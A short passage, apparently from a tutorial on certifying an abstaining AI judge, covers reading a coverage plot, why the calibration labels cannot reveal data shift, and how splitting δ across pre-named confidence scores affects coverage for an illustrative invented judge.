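| Low at first, then rises steeply | Items too hard for the judge | Try a stronger judge or a web search on the abstained items |

The plot cannot show a change in the data, because all its labels come from the calibration set. Detecting a change requires labels on new items.

A team that switches to another confidence score after seeing the plot needs new labels to certify it, since the old ones influenced the choice. Or it can name the candidate scores in advance and divide δ among them. With two candidates, the invented judge's typical coverage with 500 labels falls from 45% to about 36%, so the second score has to raise coverage by at least nine percentage points to be worth including.
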